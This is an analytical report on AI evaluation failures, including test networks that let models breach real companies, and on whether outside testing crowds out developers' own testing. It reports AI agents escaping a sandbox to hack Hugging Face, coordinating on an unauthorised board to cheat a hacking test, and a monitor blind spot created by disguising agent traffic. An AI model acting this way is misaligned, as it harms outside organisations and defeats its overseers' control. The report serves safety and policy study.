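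The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret information hidden on another machine. Developers remove some of a model's safeguards for such tests to measure its full ability, so the test is safe only if the network is cut off from the internet. Both the company that built the network and the company that supplied the model could have checked that it was.

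### How the fault came to light

The discovery began with an unrelated incident. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) says that the environment had no direct internet access and that the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

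The news led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model gained access to real systems. In four of those six, the systems belonged to the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target. In another, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real computers installed.

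Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. It came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and that Anthropic had approached about investigating the incidents. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, an intrusion from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and had found no further case as serious.

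Irregular, meanwhile, had warned its other affected clients.

| Developer | Learned of the fault | Told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own search | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | September |

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google's models entered three companies' systems in May. Google did not think this required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

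In early August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had already informed all four affected developers in late July.

### Six months without detection

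The earliest known intrusion dates from January, so the fault went unnoticed for about six months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has said when the connection first opened or whether it stayed open throughout. Anthropic said neither company knew about it until the July search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. A public software registry automatically removed the harmful package after about an hour, but nobody seems to have traced it to a test at the time.

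Five companies therefore missed the fault, though they did not have equal chances of finding it. Each developer could examine its own tests, while Irregular presumably had records of all the developers' tests.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, shows that faster detection is possible. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and it contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. However, the institute knew the connection was open, and there was more for it to notice because the models broke the limits more often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs. The rate in Anthropic's July review was about one run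 in 23,500, although that review was not limited to Irregular's tests.

Such rare events are hard to find by reading samples. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six intrusions, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Reading more transcripts might not have been enough either. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found they would have missed the run with the harmful package because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true.

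But the rarity of the intrusions does not explain why nobody found the open connection. Somebody could have checked for it, without waiting for a model to use it, by trying to open a public web page from inside the test network. A single check might not have been enough, because Irregular often changed the settings between experiments.

### What each company said went wrong

Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its partner. It said both companies could have read transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. If both companies took that approach, each would act as though it had a full stake, as the earlier illustration requires of two monitors who share a task.

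Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published after its clients' own statements, puts more weight on the difficulty of the work. A typical assessment involves thousands of simulations and has a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. The intrusions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools were little help, because they flag most of what a model does when its task is to attack something.

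Irregular also cited "human oversight", but only to explain the fictional company's name. Its staff normally check that such a name does not belong to a real company or website, but they missed a little-known web domain. Irregular said the internet access was unintentional but did not explain how it happened. A better check of the name would have protected the real company, but the models could still have reached the rest of the internet.

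Irregular and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of how widespread the fault was. Irregular traced it to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic said that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the isolation failed in at least three scenarios, which gave both companies more opportunities to notice.

It is also unclear what the misunderstanding was about. The word suggests that the two companies had different ideas of how the test should work, but Anthropic also called the fault a misconfiguration, which suggests a setting that nobody intended. OpenAI's models were also told they had no internet access, so Irregular would have needed to have the same misunderstanding with at least two clients. A fault in Irregular's own set-up seems more likely, but that doesn't explain why none of the clients found it.

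Neither company has said whose job it was to confirm that the network was sealed. Irregular promised a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions and agreeing on them with its clients, so the earlier arrangements were probably unclear. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every test (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also asks them to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. That instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

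### Did each company rely on the other?

The open connection was a failure of test safety, and nobody has reported that it led Irregular or its clients to misjudge how well a model could hack. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such reckless behaviour, but it described those audits as its own work. An evaluator can overlook a network setting and still grade a model carefully, so the case is only indirect evidence about how developers and evaluators share the work of assessing models.

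The conditions for free-riding on the safety check were present, since both companies could have done it, one good check would have been enough, and nobody seems to have assigned it. The closest published evidence of how much effort the companies made comes from Anthropic, which admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. For most tests, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

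A free-rider would behave in much the same way, guarding its own systems closely and leaving shared ones to its partner. But Anthropic may instead have underestimated the danger. It had considered hacking tests low-risk because everything in them was supposed to be fictional. It also found faulty settings in its own internal test environments, where it cannot have been relying on Irregular. Its models had made use of some of these faults, though without compromising any outside systems. Anthropic did not publish how common these faults were, so it is impossible to tell whether it was less careful when a partner was involved.

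A basic check takes little effort, which also counts against deliberate free-riding. Suppose that checking the connection costs a company 1% of what it would gain from a sealed network. In the volunteer's dilemma, two such companies would both skip the check 0.01% of the time, and all five in a group of five would skip it about 0.3% of the time. If the check cost half of the gain, the figures would be 25% and 42%. Deliberate waiting is therefore a plausible explanation only if the companies thought they had little to gain.

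That is possible, because much of the harm fell on outsiders. Martin asked Irregular and the three developers then known to be involved whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action, and none of them responded. A company that does not expect to pay for the damage from an intrusion has little reason to prevent one, even if it is the only company checking.

The fault could have gone unnoticed even if both companies had worked hard. Suppose Irregular's engineers believe that a scenario needs some internet access and carefully test that it works, while Anthropic's staff carefully check that the model's instructions match their own notes, which say there is none. If nobody compares the two sets of documents, more work of the same kind would not reveal the contradiction. The bystander effect is another possible explanation, since each company may have been willing to check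 that the test was cut off from the internet if it had known that the job was its own. Tight deadlines could also have prevented the check, whatever either company expected of the other.

Clients that share an evaluator can also free-ride on each other. Irregular had tested Claude models since at least February 2025, and its *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* calls the company a trusted partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer could easily assume that another large client had already examined the test networks, though no client has said it did so. Sharing an evaluator also let one fault affect four developers. Four separate evaluators would have been less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

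On the other hand, the shared supplier helped the warning spread. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and Google heard at about the same time. Anthropic's search therefore protected three of its competitors, which had not contributed to it. A client that expects such a warning has less reason to do its own search.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what the contracts required, how many hours each company spent on checking, and whether the developers checked Irregular's networks less thoroughly than their own. None of the companies has published this information. METR's investigation may supply some of it, since its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR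 had not published its findings by early December 2026.

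## Does outside testing of AI models reduce developers' own testing?

One worry about outside testing is that it makes developers less thorough in judging their own models. Three kinds of monitor now examine the most capable models. Developers do most of the testing. Outside evaluators such as METR examine particular risks, usually by agreement with the developer, and so do government testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

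### How the work is divided

With each major model, developers publish a system card, a report on what the model can do and how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an unusually full account of who did what before the model's release in September.

| Tester | Risks examined | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology, hacking, AI self-improvement, deception, jailbreaks | Full access, including the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies |
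| AISI | Attacks outside the limits of a task, sabotage of safety research | Simulated environments, with the model's reasoning visible |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning |
| SecureBio | Biological misuse | Versions with and without safeguards |
| Irregular | Hacking | Three sets of challenges, without public internet access |
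| Four private red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks | An interface showing which safeguard had blocked a request |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

OpenAI ran its own tests in every broad area that an outsider examined. For hacking, it used four public benchmarks and two internal ones, and its experts supervised the model as it tried to break into a browser and an operating system. It also had an outsider, Irregular, test the model's hacking ability. The section on AI self-improvement, which covers how well the model can speed up AI research, reports only OpenAI's own tests. The card therefore gives no sign that OpenAI left a whole area to outsiders, but it cannot show whether OpenAI searched less carefully in the areas they also covered.

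Anthropic seems to divide the work with outside evaluators in a similar way. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five hacking tests of its own alongside AISI's tests on simulated networks. Irregular also used one of the five, CyScenarioBench, in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, so a developer and an outside evaluator may run the same test. METR tested Claude Fable 5.1's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic described the findings as consistent with its own view that the risk was low.

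Outside testers usually work quickly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got access to OpenAI's next flagship model on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface, without seeing how the developer uses and supervises them internally. An exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning.

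### Rules that add monitors

Developers' own policies leave them much discretion over outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy as providing for external tests "as appropriate" and OpenAI's as providing for them "when available and feasible". Three sets of rules now reduce this discretion.

Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most capable models. A company may skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one it has already assessed. It may also skip the test if it has searched early and properly and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether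 the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could matter in practice. The developer must still do its own testing in every case, because the outside tests are in addition to internal ones.

Illinois chose audits instead of model tests. Its law SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with these requirements, but they remain responsible for their own assessments. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

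An audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework is limited by what the framework promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven of the twelve scored zero on the use of internal audit. If a company has promised only to test "as appropriate", an auditor may find that it kept its promise even though it tested very little. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

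The White House has a shorter timetable. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company may have to choose its auditor before the standards exist. Under the plan, companies would do more of their own checking and accept more from outside, but their commitments are voluntary.

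So none of these rules lets a developer replace its own tests with someone else's. They are less clear about how thorough the developer's own tests must be, which could let a company that wanted to do less make its tests less thorough.

### Crowding out or reinforcement

Crowding out happens when one party checks less because another party is checking. A developer might test less because it could point to an outside pass if the model later caused harm. It might also leave an area to whoever knows it best. For example, a company without access to secret information about weapons could leave part of that testing to a government tester. This would be a sensible division of labour if the tester did the work, but that part would go untested if each thought the other was doing it.

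The opposite effect, reinforcement, depends on a developer expecting outsiders to publish its mistakes, which gives it a reason to find them first. Outsiders may also find weaknesses that the developer missed, and the developer can then look for these in later models.

The earlier illustration with one flaw can include both effects. A developer that bears the full loss D from a missed flaw and works alone finds the flaw half the time. Now suppose that an outside evaluator with little time finds it 20% of the time. If the evaluator catches a flaw that the developer missed, the developer loses E instead of D. E might be the cost of a delayed release or an embarrassing report. The developer chooses p, its own chance of finding the flaw, to minimise

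0.8 × D(1 − p) + 0.2 × E(1 − p) + Dp²

and the best choice is p = 0.4 + 0.1 × E/D.

| Cost of being found out | Developer finds the flaw | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| No outside evaluator | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing | 40% | 48% |
| Same as the loss from a missed flaw | 50% | 40% |
| Twice the loss from a missed flaw | 60% | 32% |

If the developer loses nothing when an outside evaluator finds a flaw, it cuts back its own testing and the evaluator's work is almost wasted. Outside testing makes the developer search harder only when having a flaw exposed hurts the developer more than the flaw would have if nobody had noticed it before release. That could happen if, as in the Irregular incidents, much of the harm from the flaw fell on outsiders.

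Crowding out is most harmful when a developer overrates the outside test. If the developer loses nothing when the evaluator finds a flaw it missed, and believes the evaluator catches 60% of flaws when it really catches 20%, the developer's own chance of catching a flaw falls to 20%. Both then miss the flaw 64% of the time, more often than the developer would have missed it alone.

The terms of an assessment help determine how much harm a developer suffers if outside testers find a problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator in control of the text. They also mention agreements that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause would suit a developer that wants credit for inviting scrutiny without much risk. But the prospect of publicity may discourage developers from inviting outside testers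 at all. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose willing companies to legal and reputational risks that companies avoid by refusing. A legal duty to accept outside testing would remove the advantage of refusing.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how hard it is to tell the two effects apart. With one layer of protection switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection. The outside test found something useful before release, but the published dates and results don't show why OpenAI hadn't fixed the problem already. It may have missed the problem because it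 expected SecureBio to run this test, or it may simply have sent out an unfinished version.

### What outsiders found inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator works with access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

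Charnock and colleagues describe one of these flaws. Changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look like a different kind of traffic, which the system was much less likely to monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the model would probably never have found it.

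This is good evidence that outsiders can find what insiders have missed. It does not show that Anthropic had been relying on METR, since nobody had done such an assessment before, or that Anthropic searched harder afterwards. One person looked at part of one system for three weeks, so the number of weaknesses found is a poor guide to how many remained.

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had not known that its agents were hacking the company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200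 agents had used an unauthorised message board. The agents took less than four hours to work out a general way to cheat on a hacking test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the company defined the period under study as 7 to 13 July. The investigators could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to deal with gaps in the data, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing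 important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

The outside investigation did not replace OpenAI's own. OpenAI reconstructed the events itself, hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and used the work of METR and Redwood in its analysis. But any company would investigate after such a public failure, so OpenAI's response is weak evidence of how hard it looks for problems before a routine release, when nothing has gone wrong and an outside evaluator is about to start work.

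A third assessment was closer to routine testing. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents. They too found new vulnerabilities, although OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on a continuing basis. If outsiders are always present, a developer can more easily predict what they will check, which could strengthen either effect.

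Outside evaluators can also rely on a developer's own work. METR disclosed that when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the material it received included a draft review by one of Anthropic's teams. Reading the draft saved time and probably improved METR's review. But an evaluator who starts from the company's list of problems may look less hard for others, much as the developers in the code review experiment stayed near the lines the AI had flagged.

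### What a pass does not certify

Government testers have tried to discourage developers from treating government test results as approval. When the British government founded its institute in 2023, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe, and that the institute would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

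AISI's individual reports carry narrower warnings. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute explains that it switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show how the models perform for the public. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the simulated networks in the institute's tests of an earlier model lacked some of the defences a real organisation would have. These limits mainly mean that a model might do less damage in practice than in the test.

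AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour and could have missed other kinds, and the model might act differently outside a simulation. Apollo Research tested the model for three days and found little misbehaviour, but in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

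These warnings matter because a developer's own test and an outsider's can give very different impressions. OpenAI set very hard hacking problems that included a tempting target outside the assigned task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked such targets in 55% of runs, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI set up a simulated hacking contest in which an internet connection seemed to have been left open by accident, and GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500.

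OpenAI had already cautioned that a result of zero on its own test was weak evidence about other situations. AISI could not tell whether the model attacked only because it had realised that the targets were fake. A developer that skipped either test because somebody else was running the other would have lost information. The two tests overlapped much less than one would expect from their descriptions, which reduced the opportunity for free-riding.

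### A parallel from banking

Researchers have measured the effect of one public safeguard, deposit insurance, on private monitoring. Depositors discipline a bank that has become risky by withdrawing their money or demanding higher interest. If the state guarantees their money, they have less reason to monitor the bank.

Bolivia introduced explicit deposit insurance in 2001. Ioannidou and de Dreu (2006), in *The Impact of Explicit Deposit Insurance on Market Discipline*, studied how strongly deposits and interest rates responded to a bank's risk before and after the change, and compared banks with different levels of coverage. Insurance weakened the response significantly where it covered more than 60% of deposits and eliminated it where it covered all of them. Large depositors had provided most of the market discipline, and they reduced it the most after the change.

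The effect does not appear everywhere. Martinez Peria and Schmukler (2001), in *Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?*, examined Argentina, Chile and Mexico in the 1980s and 1990s and found that deposit insurance did not seem to reduce depositors' discipline of banks. Depositors may have doubted that the insurer would pay promptly and in full. A safeguard can replace private effort only if people trust it, so AISI's warnings about its own tests may help keep developers testing.

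The comparison with AI is limited because deposit insurance pays for the loss, which leaves an insured depositor with almost no stake. An outside test may make a loss less likely, but the developer still bears its share of any loss that occurs. The Bolivian result is therefore a better guide to what would happen if a law or court treated passing an outside test as proof of due care, because that would remove part of the developer's stake. Adding an evaluator without such a rule should have a weaker effect.

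The same amount of crowding out could still do more harm in AI than in banking. Many depositors know little about their bank, and supervisors can do much of the monitoring for them. An AI developer knows more about its model than any outsider and decides what outsiders may see. If the developer tested less, an evaluator with three days or three weeks could not make up the difference.

### What would count as evidence

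No published study appears to have measured whether outside testing changes how much testing developers do. The most direct evidence would be records of the hours a developer's staff spent on each risk, and the number and variety of tests they ran, before and after outsiders began to examine that risk. Companies do not routinely publish these records.

The existing studies measure things related to developers' own testing. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares what developers disclose about their chemical and biological tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* looks at how far outsiders can verify a system card. A developer can test more and publish less, especially if it sends the details privately to a government tester, as several do.

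Counting the tests in system cards would also be misleading because a shorter list can mean that a developer has dropped tests that are no longer informative. For example, OpenAI dropped two of its older hacking tests before GPT-6 Astra because models had become too good at them.

Computing time is also hard to interpret. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 hours on a standard graphics processor, or about 23 years on a single processor. This excludes the computing used by the models that attacked it. OpenAI adds that its newer attack methods achieve more with the same computing, so a lower figure next year would not necessarily mean a weaker search.

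Comparing developers' testing before and after November 2023, when AISI began testing, would not show whether outside testing reduces their own. Models have become far more capable since then, which gives developers more to test regardless of outside testing. Comparing different risks within one company would help. In an invented example, a developer spends 1,000 hours per model testing for biology risks and 1,000 testing for AI self-improvement. An outside evaluator then starts testing biology only. Two years later, the developer spends 1,300 hours per model on biology and 1,600 on self-improvement. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the developer is spending 19% less on biology than it would have without the evaluator, even though a before-and-after comparison would show an increase.

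That assumption is strong, because evaluators do not choose what to test at random. They may choose models whose dangers are growing fastest, which would hide crowding out, or models that the developer has already mostly finished testing. Researchers would also have to exclude the hours staff spend helping the evaluators. Otherwise, an outside test would seem to increase the developer's own testing because staff had to set up accounts and answer questions.

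A developer that spends fewer hours on testing may have become careless, or may only have stopped duplicating work. To help tell which, researchers could also measure the share of outsiders' discoveries that the developer had already made. Before each outside test, the developer would deposit a sealed list of the weaknesses it knew about. If an evaluator then found ten weaknesses and six were on the list, the share would be 60%. A fall in both the share and the hours over several models would suggest harmful crowding out. The share would understate the developer's skill if evaluators deliberately looked where the developer had not, so researchers would have to ask evaluators to search in the same way each time.

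Companies and researchers can collect such records before the Illinois audits begin. A developer that logged its testing hours and discoveries in 2027 would have a year of figures from before its first compulsory audit. But the law will apply to all large developers at once, so researchers would lack a comparison group, as did those who studied the Danish repeal. Legislators could avoid this by phasing in the audits and choosing the order of companies at random.
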